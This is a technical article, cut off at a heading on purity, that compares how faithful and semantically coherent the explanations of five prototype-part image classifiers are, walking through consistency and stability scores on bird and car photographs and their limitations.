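# How faithful are the explanations of ProtoPNet, ProtoTree, TesNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net? The side-by-side evaluations on CUB and Stanford Cars

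## The five networks and what their explanations claim

A prototype-part network is an image classifier that compares regions of a photograph with learned examples and adds up the matches to predict a class. Its designers intend each learned example, or *prototype*, to stand for one visual part, such as the striped crown of a sparrow or the headlight of a particular car. The explanation for a prediction is a list of which prototypes matched, where they matched, and how much each match contributed to the predicted class.

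Prototype-part networks belong to a wider effort to build machine-learning models whose workings people can inspect. Most image classifiers are deep neural networks, and the usual way to explain one is post hoc, with a separate method, such as a heat map of influential pixels, that approximates what the trained network computed. In a prototype-part network, the comparisons with prototypes that serve as the explanation are a step in the computation. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the original model, ProtoPNet, and many researchers have since altered its components. Several groups have scored four of the successors, ProtoTree, TesNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net, side by side with ProtoPNet, mostly on photographs of birds and sometimes on photographs of cars. Their evaluations bear on whether the pictures a user sees match what the model used, a question that the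 early papers settled by argument and example.

### ProtoPNet, step by step

ProtoPNet first passes a 224-by-224-pixel photograph through a *backbone*, a convolutional network (VGG, ResNet or DenseNet in the original paper) pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The backbone turns the photograph into a 7-by-7 grid, with a vector of numbers at each position that encodes the visual content around it. Chen and colleagues chose a vector length of 128, 256 or 512 by cross-validation. A prototype is another vector of the same length. Each class has its own ten prototypes, so a network for 200 bird species has 2,000.

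The network then measures how far each prototype $p$ lies from each grid vector $z$ and converts the distance into a similarity score:

$$s(z,p)=\log\frac{\lVert z-p\rVert_2^2+1}{\lVert z-p\rVert_2^2+\epsilon}$$

Here $\lVert z-p\rVert_2$ is the Euclidean (L2) distance, and $\epsilon$ is a small positive constant that keeps the fraction finite when the two vectors coincide. The score is close to zero for distant vectors and rises steeply as the distance shrinks, to a maximum of $\log(1/\epsilon)$. In one example from the paper, a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow scores 3.954 against a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 against the head of a Brewer's sparrow. These scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

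For each prototype, the 49 scores form a *similarity map*, which shows roughly where the prototype matches the image. The network keeps only the highest score in each map, a step known as max pooling. A final linear layer then computes a total for each class by multiplying every prototype's score by its weight for that class and adding up the products. The network predicts the class with the highest total. In the paper's example, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the bird's head scores 6.499 against one prototype of its species and the wing scores 4.392 against another.

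Training has three stages. In the first, gradient descent adjusts the backbone and the prototypes together. The loss includes the usual penalty for wrong labels and two other terms. One pulls at least one grid vector of each training image close to a prototype of the image's class, and the other pushes the image's vectors away from the prototypes of other classes. The second stage, *projection*, replaces each prototype with the nearest grid vector from any training image of the same class. The third stage tunes the last layer, with a penalty that drives the weights between a class and other classes' prototypes towards zero, so that the model relies less on reasoning such as "this is a wren because it does not look like a gull".

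Projection replaces each prototype, an abstract point in a space with hundreds of dimensions, with the vector at a known position in a known training image, which justifies showing a photograph for that prototype. Chen and colleagues also proved that projection does not change a correct prediction if the prototypes move only slightly and the winning class led by a large enough margin.

The last step is to draw the match on the image. The default method, *upsampling*, enlarges the 7-by-7 similarity map to the size of the photograph and overlays it as a heat map. ProtoPNet then draws the smallest rectangle that encloses the top 5% of pixels in the enlarged map, called the *highlighted region*. In a photograph of this size, the top 5% is about 2,500 pixels, which would fill a 50-by-50 square if they were packed together. The same procedure, applied to the training image that supplied the prototype,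 produces the prototype's own picture.

Upsampling assumes that a high score in one part of the grid, such as the upper right corner, comes from the same part of the photograph. Convolutional layers preserve the spatial order of positions, but a vector deep in the backbone also depends on pixels well outside its own 32-by-32-pixel cell, and upsampling does not account for them. The rectangle is therefore an estimate of where the evidence lies, and the network does not use it in any computation.

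### What the other four networks change

Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020), in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, replaced ProtoPNet's long sum with a binary decision tree. Each internal node of a ProtoTree holds one prototype. The similarity between the prototype $p$ and the closest grid vector $z$ is $\exp(-\lVert z-p\rVert)$, which lies between 0 and 1 and serves as the probability of sending the image to the right-hand branch; the remaining probability goes to the left. The tree is "soft" because every image reaches every leaf with some probability, which is the product of the probabilities along the path. The prediction is the average of the leaves' class distributions, weighted by those probabilities. Because prototypes belong to nodes, many species share them. A tree of height 9 starts with 511 prototypes for the bird data, and pruning the uninformative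 leaves reduces this to about 202. A user can read only the most probable path, which has 8.3 nodes on average and gave the same prediction as the full soft tree for 99.9% of test images. However, a left turn records that a part is absent, so an explanation can consist largely of things the bird does not have.

*Interpretable Image Recognition by Constructing Transparent Embedding Space* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced TesNet, which keeps ProtoPNet's ten prototypes per class and linear last layer but scores similarity by inner product instead of distance. The prototypes are called basis concepts, and each is forced to have length one. The score $z^{\top}p$ is therefore the length of the grid vector's projection onto the concept's direction, and it grows when the two vectors align better or when the grid vector gets longer. One loss term pushes the ten concepts of a class towards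 right angles with each other, on the reasoning that a head concept and a tail concept should not overlap. Another treats the ten concepts of a class as spanning a subspace and pushes the subspaces of different classes apart. The right angles can hold only within a class, because the vectors have 64 or 128 entries and a 128-dimensional space contains at most 128 mutually orthogonal directions, far fewer than the 2,000 concepts. Concepts are projected onto training patches as in ProtoPNet, except that the patch is chosen by the largest inner product instead of the smallest distance.

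*Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment* (Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues, 2021) introduces ProtoPool, in which all classes share one pool of 202 prototypes. Each class has up to ten slots, and each slot is a probability distribution over the pool. ProtoPool learns which prototype to assign to each slot by gradient descent, using the Gumbel-Softmax trick. The trick adds random noise to a slot's values, divides the result by a temperature and applies a softmax, which produces positive numbers that sum to one. As the temperature falls, nearly all the probability collects on a single prototype, so the slot is matched to that prototype without any step that blocks the gradient. A further loss term discourages two slots of the same class from having the same prototype.

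ProtoPool also changes the score. Its *focal similarity* subtracts the average of the similarity map from its maximum:

$$g_p=\max_{z}\,g_p(z)-\operatorname*{mean}_{z}\,g_p(z)$$

where $g_p(z)$ is ProtoPNet's log-ratio similarity. A prototype that matches everywhere, as a patch of sky might, now scores close to zero, and only a narrow peak earns a high value. In one example from the paper the maximum is 6.10 and the average 0.52, so the focal similarity is 5.58. Every position in the map enters this score, if only through the average, whereas ProtoPNet uses the peak alone. Swapping focal similarity for ProtoPNet's version barely moved accuracy on the birds (85.5% against 85.3%), so its case has to rest on what it does for the explanations.

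*PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues) departs furthest from the original by dropping prototype vectors and using each channel of the backbone's feature map as a prototype. Each grid position stores one number per channel, with 768 channels in the ConvNeXt-tiny backbone and 2,048 in ResNet-50. A softmax across the channels makes the values at each position sum to one, so that ideally one channel has a value near 1 and the rest are near 0. Max pooling over the grid then gives each prototype a presence score between 0 and 1. The last layer multiplies these scores by weights that are never negative and are zero in more than 99% of cases. As a result, absent parts never count in favour of a class, and a photograph with no familiar parts gets near-zero scores for all classes.

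PIP-Net is first pretrained without class labels. It alters a photograph in two ways that a person would still consider similar and compares the vectors of channel values at matching positions. The loss is the negative logarithm of the two vectors' inner product. It is zero only if both views put all their weight on the same channel, and 0.69 if both split it evenly between the same two channels. A second term pushes every channel to be active somewhere in each batch of images, since otherwise the network could reach zero loss by assigning every patch in the dataset to one channel. Training then adds class labels and keeps both pretraining losses. On CUB, 495 prototypes keep a non-zero weight with ConvNeXt and 731 with ResNet-50, and a single prediction uses about ten or twelve of them. The grid is much finer than ProtoPNet's, at 26 by 26 with ConvNeXt and 28 by 28 with ResNet-50, because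 PIP-Net changes the last layers of the backbone to shrink the image less.

| Network | Prototypes on CUB | Class-specific or shared | Similarity ($d$ = L2 distance to the grid vector) | Usual backbone on CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 2,000 before pruning | class-specific | log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), maximum over positions | VGG, ResNet-34 or -152, DenseNet (ImageNet) |
| ProtoTree | about 202 | shared, one per tree node | exp(−d), at the closest position | ResNet-50 (iNaturalist) |
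| TesNet | 2,000 | class-specific | inner product with a unit vector, maximum over positions | VGG, ResNet-34 or -152, DenseNet (ImageNet) |
| ProtoPool | 202 | shared pool | log-ratio similarity, maximum minus mean | ResNet-50 (iNaturalist); also ResNet-34 and -152 (ImageNet) |
| PIP-Net | 495 (ConvNeXt) to 731 (ResNet-50) | shared channels | softmax across channels, maximum over positions | ConvNeXt-tiny or ResNet-50 |

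The last column shows why results from different papers should be compared with caution. ProtoPool's accuracy on the birds is 80.3% with a ResNet-34 pretrained on ImageNet and 85.5% with a ResNet-50 pretrained on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs much closer to the bird task than ImageNet. A five-point gap between two prototype networks can therefore come from the backbone. The number of prototypes also varies with the setup. Rymarczyk and colleagues list 1,655 prototypes for ProtoPNet on ResNet-34, down from the initial 2,000, because an optional step prunes prototypes whose nearest patches come from mixed classes.

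### The bird and car photographs

Nearly all the comparisons use Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB). It has 5,994 training and 5,794 test photographs of 200 bird species, or about 30 training images per species. The species differ in small details such as an eye stripe or the color of the wing bars, which suits a method that bases its classifications on parts. CUB also provides a bounding box around each bird, and the ProtoPNet and TesNet experiments used images cropped to this box. Cropping makes the task easier. A VGG-19 ProtoPNet reached 78.0% accuracy on cropped birds and 72.7% on full photographs.

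CUB is valuable for judging explanations because annotators also marked the locations of 15 body parts in each photograph, including the beak, crown, throat, wings, legs and tail, and noted which are visible. All five networks train on species names alone. An evaluator can use the part labels to check which parts fall inside a prototype's highlighted region, rather than relying on taste. The two most common scores of this type, consistency and stability, come from *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (2022), which first uses the dataset's part annotations to compute the object part that each prototype corresponds to in each image. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) also describes the consistency score as based on keypoints provided by the dataset. The purity score in the PIP-Net paper uses the same bird parts.

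Stanford Cars, the other standard dataset, has 8,144 training and 8,041 test photographs of 196 car models. Its annotations give each car's model and bounding box but not its parts, so checking whether a prototype that seems to show a headlight also lands on headlights in other photographs would require labelling the parts first. All five networks have published accuracies on Stanford Cars, but scores that depend on part labels exist only for CUB. A claim that a network has more coherent prototypes "on birds and cars" therefore needs another kind of evidence for the cars.

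### One picture, two claims

When ProtoPNet shows a rectangle on a woodpecker's head beside a prototype of a woodpecker's head, a user will naturally conclude that the prototype stands for the head in every photograph and that the network predicted the species because of what is inside the rectangle. The first conclusion depends on *semantic coherence*, the degree to which a prototype matches the same human-nameable part from image to image. The second depends on *faithfulness*, the degree to which the explanation shows what the model used for its prediction. A network can do well on one and badly on the other.

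A toy example from the PIP-Net paper shows one way an explanation can be faithful while its prototype is incoherent. Two children in a set of clip-art pictures are happy if the picture contains a sun or a dog and sad if it contains neither. Training encourages an ordinary prototype network to learn a single prototype that matches both suns and dogs, since both indicate the same class. This prototype is incoherent because it doesn't correspond to any single part. The explanation can still be entirely faithful if the network relied on the region it highlights, whether that is a sun or a dog.

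The reverse case is harder to notice. Suppose a prototype's rectangle falls on the head in every photograph, but much of its similarity score comes from the color of the back, which reaches the same grid vector through the deep layers of the backbone. The prototype would look coherent when checked against the part labels, but a user would be wrong to conclude that the head determined the score.

An explanation can also be faithful when the network's reasons are bad. Nauta and colleagues show a ProtoTree node that separates the gray catbird from the black tern by the presence of a green leaf, because terns in the training images usually have sky or water behind them. If the network does route birds by the leaf, an explanation that displays the leaf is faithful, and a user can learn from it that the model has picked up a bias.

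The designers made both claims, on different grounds. They based the claim of faithfulness on the architecture. Chen and colleagues wrote that their network's explanations are "actually used during classification", unlike post-hoc ones, and Nauta and colleagues called the visualized ProtoTree a faithful explanation because the vector behind each displayed patch is the one that routes the image. The argument is sound for the second half of the path from pixels to prediction. ProtoPNet's last layer weights and adds the same similarity scores that appear in the explanation, so anyone can retrace the arithmetic from score to class. The first half, from pixels to score, runs through the whole backbone, which is as opaque as in any other deep network. The user sees only an enlarged 7-by-7 map of that half, and nothing in the architecture guarantees that the rectangle contains the pixels that produced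 the score.

The early evidence for semantic coherence was a handful of pictures. Chen and colleagues showed the image patches nearest to three prototypes: heads of black-footed albatrosses, yellow wing stripes of golden-winged warblers, and the feet of a gull. They stated that a prototype's nearest patches generally share one concept, but chose not to quantify this, saying that it would require fine-grained labels made for the purpose. Nauta and colleagues conceded that it is not always clear why ProtoTree rates an image as similar to a prototype. *This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of these models, lists the reasons why people regard ProtoPNet as inherently interpretable: its decision layer is a simple linear model, its decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. A reader can verify the first two from the equations, but the third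 has to be tested empirically, and the result can differ for each trained network.

In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) added noise too faint for people to see to bird photographs that ProtoPNet had classified correctly. In one case, ProtoPNet still predicted the correct species but matched a bird-head prototype to the bird's stomach, with a higher score than the head had received. The researchers also trained ProtoPNet with JPEG compression on half of the species and found that similarity scores dropped sharply when a test photograph lacked the compression artefacts. A rectangle marking the matched part of the bird would not reveal this dependence. Because the noise was crafted for the purpose and the paper presents individual examples, it shows that such failures can occur, but not how common they are in ordinary photographs. This early work gave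 researchers reason to measure coherence and faithfulness, and they have since devised numerical scores for both. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) gathers many of these metrics in one software library and applies them to four datasets.

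## Consistency and stability: one protocol for four of the networks on CUB

A few example pictures cannot show whether a prototype consistently matches one part of the bird, because the designers choose which pictures to print. Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022) proposed two scores to replace such pictures. Their paper, *Is ProtoPNet Really Explainable?*, was later published as *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*. The consistency score measures whether a prototype matches the same part in different photographs, and the stability score measures whether it still matches the same parts after noise is added to a photograph.

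Huang and colleagues applied both scores to ProtoPNet, ProtoTree, TesNet and ProtoPool on CUB. They also included Deformable ProtoPNet, a variant whose prototypes have several parts that can move relative to one another. They did not include PIP-Net, which other researchers have since scored separately.

### From a similarity map to two scores

ProtoPNet's usual rectangle varies in size, and a larger rectangle contains more parts by chance, so Huang and colleagues used a region of fixed size for every network. They first cropped each photograph to the bird's bounding box. They then enlarged the similarity map to the size of the photograph, found its highest point and centered a 72-by-72-pixel box on it. This box covers about 10% of a 224-by-224-pixel photograph and, because of the cropping, usually a good share of the bird.

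CUB marks each of its 15 parts with a single point. The parts are the back, beak, belly, breast, crown, forehead, nape, tail and throat, and the left and right eye, leg and wing. A part is covered if its point lies inside the box. For a prototype $p$ and a photograph $x$, the list $o_p(x)$ has 15 entries, with a one for each covered part and a zero for each of the others. A second list, $u(x)$, has a one for each part that is visible in the photograph.

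The consistency score first computes, for each part $i$, how often the box covers the part when the part is visible:

$$a_p^i=\frac{\sum_{x\in I_p}o_p^i(x)}{\sum_{x\in I_p}u^i(x)}$$

Here $I_p$ is the set of test photographs of the prototype's own species, about 29 on average. A prototype counts as consistent if this share reaches 0.8 for at least one part. The score is the proportion of consistent prototypes among all $M$ prototypes in the network:

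$$S_{\text{con}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{p}\mathbb{1}\{\max_i a_p^i\ge 0.8\}$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise.

For the stability score, Huang and colleagues add random noise $\xi$ to each photograph, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2, and compute the list of covered parts again. The score is the proportion of photographs in which the two lists are identical, averaged over all prototypes:

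$$S_{\text{sta}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{p}\frac{1}{|I_p|}\sum_{x\in I_p}\mathbb{1}\{o_p(x)=o_p(x+\xi)\}$$

The visibility of the noise depends on the scale of the pixel values, which the formula does not specify. If the values run from 0 to 1, a standard deviation of 0.2 makes the image very grainy. On the rescaled values that networks pretrained on ImageNet usually receive, the noise is much fainter, because the same standard deviation amounts to about 11 of 255 brightness levels.

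An invented example shows how the two calculations work. Suppose that a prototype belongs to a species with ten test photographs, and that the box covers the parts as follows:

| Part (invented data) | Photographs where it is visible | Photographs where the box covers it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | 9 | 8 | 0.89 |
| Crown | 10 | 7 | 0.70 |
| Left wing | 5 | 1 | 0.20 |

If the other twelve parts have lower shares than the beak, the highest share is 0.89 and the prototype is consistent. If the box had missed the beak one more time, the share would have been 7/9, or 0.78, and the prototype would have counted as inconsistent, the same label given to a prototype whose box lands all over the bird.

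Suppose that noise leaves the list of covered parts unchanged in six of the ten photographs. In three others the box shifts slightly and loses the crown or gains the throat, and in the last it jumps from the head to the tail. All four changes count equally, so the prototype's stability is 0.6. If a second prototype had a highest share of 0.5 and a stability of 0.9, a network with only these two prototypes would score 50% for consistency and 75% for stability.

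Real prototypes can differ much more in their highest share. Huang and colleagues show two for the yellow-billed cuckoo. One covers the head in nearly every photograph, with a highest share of 0.97. The other moves between the wing, belly and feet. Huang and colleagues report its highest share as 0.13 in one part of the paper and 0.33 in another, both far below the threshold.

### Results on five backbones

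Huang and colleagues computed the scores with five backbones pretrained on ImageNet. Each cell below gives consistency and then stability, in percent.

| Network | ResNet-34 | ResNet-152 | VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 10.0 / 21.6 | 16.4 / 23.2 | 17.6 / 19.8 | 21.5 / 24.4 | 18.8 / 28.9 |
| ProtoPNet | 15.1 / 53.8 | 28.3 / 56.7 | 31.6 / 60.4 | 24.9 / 58.9 | 21.2 / 58.2 |
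| ProtoPool | 32.4 / 57.6 | 35.7 / 58.4 | 36.2 / 62.7 | 48.5 / 55.3 | 40.6 / 61.2 |
| TesNet | 53.3 / 65.4 | 48.6 / 60.0 | 46.8 / 58.2 | 63.1 / 66.1 | 62.2 / 67.5 |

Depending on the backbone, between 68% and 85% of ProtoPNet's prototypes do not consistently match any one of the 15 parts by this standard. The original paper's pictures of prototypes whose nearest patches were all albatross heads or all warbler wings were therefore not typical.

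TesNet has the highest consistency on all five backbones, followed by ProtoPool, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. The gaps between them depend heavily on the backbone. ProtoPNet's consistency more than doubles from ResNet-34 to VGG-19, where it trails ProtoPool by only 4.6 points. Comparing networks on different backbones can reverse this order, since ProtoPool reaches 48.5% on DenseNet-121 and TesNet reaches 46.8% on VGG-19.

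ProtoTree has by far the lowest stability, between 19.8% and 28.9% depending on the backbone, while ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and TesNet all score between 53.8% and 67.5%. These three are harder to rank because their order changes with the backbone. On VGG-19, TesNet falls below both ProtoPool and ProtoPNet, and on DenseNet-121, ProtoPool falls below ProtoPNet. ProtoPNet and ProtoPool differ by at most 3.8 points on any backbone, and the table doesn't show how much a network's score would vary between training runs.

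### Stricter tests of stability

The published version, *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, includes two other ways to compute stability. One keeps the random noise but compares the boxes instead of the parts inside them. It counts the match as stable if the intersection over union (IoU) of the two boxes, which is the area they share divided by the total area they cover, is at least 0.8.

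The other replaces random noise with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that uses the network's own gradients to find the small changes that do the most damage. Here it looks for changes that lower the ten highest values in the similarity map and raise the ten lowest. All these results come from ResNet-34.

| Version of the stability score | ProtoTree | ProtoPNet | ProtoPool | TesNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
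| Random noise, same parts in the box | 21.6 | 53.8 | 57.6 | 65.4 |
| Random noise, IoU of at least 0.8 | 18.2 | 35.1 | 38.5 | 56.7 |
| PGD attack | 16.4 | 26.2 | 39.9 | 53.1 |

The four networks keep their order, which Huang and colleagues take as support for the original score, but the gaps between them change a great deal. TesNet's lead over ProtoPNet grows from 11.6 points with the original score to 21.6 with IoU and 26.9 under attack. ProtoPNet loses half its stability under attack, while TesNet loses less than a fifth. The original score therefore understates how much more stable TesNet's prototypes are than ProtoPNet's, at least on this backbone.

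The IoU version is much stricter about movement because, in effect, a prototype passes only if its best match stays in the same grid cell. Two 72-pixel boxes shifted along one axis reach a ratio of 0.8 only if the shift is 8 pixels or less. A cell in a 7-by-7 grid is 32 pixels wide, so if the peak moves to the neighboring cell, the ratio drops to about 0.38.

ProtoPNet's fall from 53.8% to 35.1% implies that in at least 18.7% of cases the box moved appreciably while the list of covered parts stayed the same. This can happen when the box covers no part either before or after the noise is added. The formula compares two lists of 15 entries, so a prototype that matches a branch before the noise and a patch of sky afterwards counts as perfectly stable, because both lists contain only zeros. The published figures do not separate these cases from those in which the box moved but still covered the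 same one or two parts. Leaving out photographs in which the box covers no part either time would remove the problem.

### The effect of the part labels

The 15 points are unevenly spread over the bird. Seven (the beak, crown, forehead, throat, nape and both eyes) lie on or beside the head, while the tail and each wing have only one each. A prototype needs only one part with a share of 0.8 to count as consistent, so a prototype that matches the head has several chances to pass. A prototype that matches the outer edge of the wing may fail even if it finds the same edge in every photograph, because the wing's single point lies outside the box.

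The crowding has the opposite effect on stability. All 15 entries must stay the same, and a small shift can easily add or drop a point near the head but may change nothing over the belly. Two networks that are equally sensitive to noise could therefore receive different stability scores because one has more head prototypes.

Neither formula subtracts the score a network could get without recognizing any part. The photographs are cropped to the bird, so a box fixed at the center of the frame would cover some part of the body in many of them. Noise would never move the box, so it would also be perfectly stable. It might even pass the consistency test for a species usually photographed in the same pose.

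### Different rules for shared prototypes

The formulas assume that each prototype belongs to one species, as in ProtoPNet and TesNet. ProtoTree and ProtoPool share prototypes between species, so *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* uses a separate rule for each network. It scores a ProtoTree prototype on the 30 photographs that match it most strongly, because a species has around 30 photographs. It scores a ProtoPool prototype on the photographs of the species with the highest assignment score for that prototype.

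ProtoTree's rule selects its strongest matches. This could raise its score, because those matches should be the easiest to keep in place, or lower it, because they can come from several species with different markings and typical poses. On every backbone, ProtoTree's stability is less than half that of any other network. That gap is too large to attribute to the choice of photographs without further evidence, but the experiment does not rule that explanation out.

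The rule for ProtoPool probably makes the network look more coherent than it is. If all 200 species use their ten slots, 202 prototypes fill 2,000 slots, or about ten slots each. The benchmark scores a prototype only on the species to which it is most strongly assigned and ignores the other nine or so. A prototype that matches the wing of one species and the throat of another would pass if it stayed on the wing in photographs of the first. A user who sees the same prototype in explanations for different species will assume that it means the same thing in each, which the benchmark does not test.

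ProtoPool's small number of prototypes also makes its figures less precise. If we treat its 202 prototypes as independent draws, a consistency near 36% has a standard error of about 3.4 points, compared with about one point for ProtoPNet's 2,000. ProtoPool's 4.6-point lead on VGG-19 is not much larger than that error, but its 23.6-point lead on DenseNet-121 is far too large for sampling error to explain.

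### The box and the pixels behind the score

Neither score measures whether the box marks the pixels that produced the prototype's similarity score, so a prototype can receive full marks even if those pixels are elsewhere in the photograph. High consistency supports a claim of faithfulness only if the box marks those pixels.

*Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) shows how much these scores depend on the way a prototype's image region is located. It introduces PixPNet, a modified ProtoPNet, and scores the same trained networks with two methods. The first enlarges the similarity map, as is usual, and the second calculates which pixels can affect the matched grid position. With a VGG-16 backbone, consistency is 44.1% by the first method and 69.5% by the second, and stability is 42.4% and 51.6%. With ResNet-50, consistency is 53.5% by the first method and 47.9% by the second. The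 prototypes are identical in each pair, so these differences come entirely from how the region is located. They are as large as many of the gaps between the networks in Huang and colleagues' table.

The scores also give every prototype the same weight, whether or not it matters to the prediction. *Tell me why* (2025), which adapts both scores to FunnyBirds, a collection of computer-generated birds, points out that the prototypes displayed in an explanation often account for less than half of the final prediction. A network could have many consistent prototypes and still base most of its decisions on the inconsistent ones.

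### Accuracy and consistency

Huang and colleagues also concluded that more accurate networks have more consistent and stable prototypes. They reasoned that a network whose prototypes match different body parts in different photographs will make mistakes, because it will compare the head in a test photograph with the stomach in a training photograph. If this is right, designers don't have to choose between accuracy and interpretability.

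Three observations support the claim. On each backbone, the more accurate networks generally have higher scores. On ResNet-34, for instance, accuracy rises from 70.1% for ProtoTree to 79.2% for ProtoPNet, 80.3% for ProtoPool and 82.8% for TesNet, and consistency rises in the same order. ProtoPNet is also more accurate on species with a larger share of consistent prototypes, and its consistency rises during training.

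The comparison between networks covers only six designs: the four discussed here, Deformable ProtoPNet, and the researchers' own improved model. These differ from each other in many ways. TesNet's loss terms may make it both more accurate and more consistent, without either property causing the other. The comparison between species has a similar weakness, since a bird that always appears in the same pose is easier to classify and also gives a prototype fewer chances to drift. The third observation adds little, because almost anything a network learns will improve during training.

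In some of the same paper's results, however, consistency or stability is lower where accuracy is higher. ProtoPNet has its two highest consistency scores, 28.3% and 31.6%, on ResNet-152 and VGG-19, where its accuracy is lowest, at 78.0% on both. Pretraining on iNaturalist provides a clearer test because it raises accuracy sharply. With a ResNet-50 pretrained on iNaturalist, ProtoTree's accuracy is 82.2%, compared with at most 73.2% on the five ImageNet backbones. Its consistency, 16.4%, is no better than on those backbones, and its stability, 18.4%, is lower than on any of them. ProtoPool's accuracy rises to 85.5%, but its stability drops to 45.8%, almost ten points below its lowest ImageNet result.

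Combining several networks can raise accuracy without improving consistency. When Huang and colleagues combined ProtoPNets with a VGG, a ResNet and a DenseNet backbone by voting, accuracy rose to 84.8%. Voting left the prototypes unchanged, so the combination's consistency, 23.9%, equals the average of the scores for VGG-19, ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121.

*OPAL* (2026), a newer prototype network, offers more direct evidence because it compares versions of the same model. Removing two of its components, a softmax across channels and max pooling over positions, barely lowers accuracy on CUB but markedly worsens consistency and stability. Accuracy is therefore a poor substitute for measuring consistency and stability, even if all three often rise together when designers improve a network.

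### Cars, other objects and transformers

*Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* states that the networks rank in the same order on Stanford Cars as on CUB, but it reports only accuracy for cars, not consistency. ResNet-34 is the only backbone with results for all four networks: 86.6% for ProtoTree, 88.8% for ProtoPNet, 89.3% for ProtoPool and 90.9% for TesNet. On the other five backbones, the table covers only ProtoPNet and TesNet, with TesNet ahead by 1.2 to 4.2 points.

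Results on PartImageNet, a dataset of 158 classes with labels for 41 kinds of parts, are better evidence that the order extends beyond birds. Huang and colleagues scored ProtoPNet and TesNet on it with the same five backbones as before. TesNet is more consistent on every backbone, with scores from 23.9% to 48.1%, compared with 10.6% to 27.3% for ProtoPNet. Huang and colleagues also tested both networks on CUB with three vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches. The patches can be rearranged into a grid and prototypes attached as usual. With these backbones, ProtoPNet scores between 12.3% and 27.3% for consistency and TesNet between 29.0% and 38.4%.

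TesNet is more consistent than ProtoPNet in all thirteen direct comparisons, across two datasets and two families of backbones. This is the best-supported result in the benchmark, though the gap varies from about 8 to 41 points. ProtoPool and ProtoTree have no such results on PartImageNet or with transformers, so their rankings depend on CUB and on the special scoring rules.

The PartImageNet results also show that one can conclude little from the absolute level of stability. ProtoPNet's stability there is about 70% on every backbone, at least 9 points higher than on CUB, although its consistency is lower on four of the five backbones. The higher stability doesn't necessarily mean that the prototypes are more robust, because sparser or coarser part labels give the list of covered parts fewer ways to change, which would raise the score by itself.

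### How later papers use the benchmark

Researchers who propose a new network now often report these two scores beside Huang and colleagues' figures for the older ones. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* gives the same values as the original evaluation in every cell for ProtoTree, ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and TesNet, including 53.3% and 65.4% for TesNet on ResNet-34. This match is not a replication, so any error in the original scores carries over to the newer table.

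The new method in that paper splits the classification layer of an already trained network into prototypes, three per species. It reaches 62.3% consistency and 79.5% stability on ResNet-34. On DenseNet-121, its stated leads over earlier networks are 3.8 points in consistency and 23.7 in stability, but each is measured against a different network, and neither network is TesNet. In the same table, its leads over TesNet are 2.1 and 16.7 points. On DenseNet-161, TesNet has the higher consistency, 62.2% against 60.0%.

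*Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* also copies the scores, but its comparison table takes them from different backbones. It lists ProtoPool's consistency on ResNet-152, 35.7%, and TesNet's on DenseNet-121, 63.1%, a gap of 27.4 points. When both networks use the same backbone, the gap is about half as large, at 12.9 points on ResNet-152 and 14.6 on DenseNet-121.

Retraining the older networks avoids this problem, and *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (2025) does so with DINOv2, a vision transformer pretrained without class labels. The paper uses three or five prototypes per class for the older networks instead of ten. It keeps the transformer's original weights fixed and inserts copies of its 4th, 8th and 12th blocks, with two layers in each copy set to zero. Each copy passes its input through unchanged at first, so training starts from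 the pretrained features. The joint phase adjusts only the copied blocks and the prototypes. The other settings follow the original implementations.

On Stanford Cars, the retrained networks have the following accuracies, in percent:

| Network | Prototypes per class | Smaller transformer (ViT-S) | Larger transformer (ViT-B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 3 | 78.16 | 86.47 |
| ProtoPNet | 5 | 79.51 | 86.75 |
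| TesNet | 3 | 80.97 | 87.33 |
| TesNet | 5 | 82.55 | 87.15 |

TesNet is again more accurate than ProtoPNet, by about three points with the smaller transformer and less than one with the larger. ProtoPool appears in the paper's example images of birds but has no row in the results for cars. These results also measure only accuracy, so they confirm that TesNet remains the better classifier with a different backbone but don't test whether its car prototypes are coherent.

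The paper's own model provides another check on the two scores. It can restrict prototype learning to patches of the bird, using any of several methods to separate the bird from the background. Without this step, its consistency on CUB is 29.67% and its stability 82.85%, so most prototypes did not keep to a single part from one photograph to the next, but noise seldom changed which parts they covered. With one of the methods, consistency rises to 51.01%, while stability and accuracy change by about half a point or less. With another, consistency reaches 66.40%, with stability at 82.97%.

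## Purity: do a prototype's best matches show the same bird part?

*Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* does not report a consistency score for PIP-Net. Purity, like consistency, measures semantic coherence using CUB's part labels. It is the share of a prototype's ten best-matching image patches that contain the same annotated part. Nauta and colleagues devised this score when they introduced PIP-Net, and used it to compare their network with ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and ProtoPool. They did not score TesNet, which leads on consistency, so neither comparison includes both TesNet and PIP-Net.

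### From ten patches to one score

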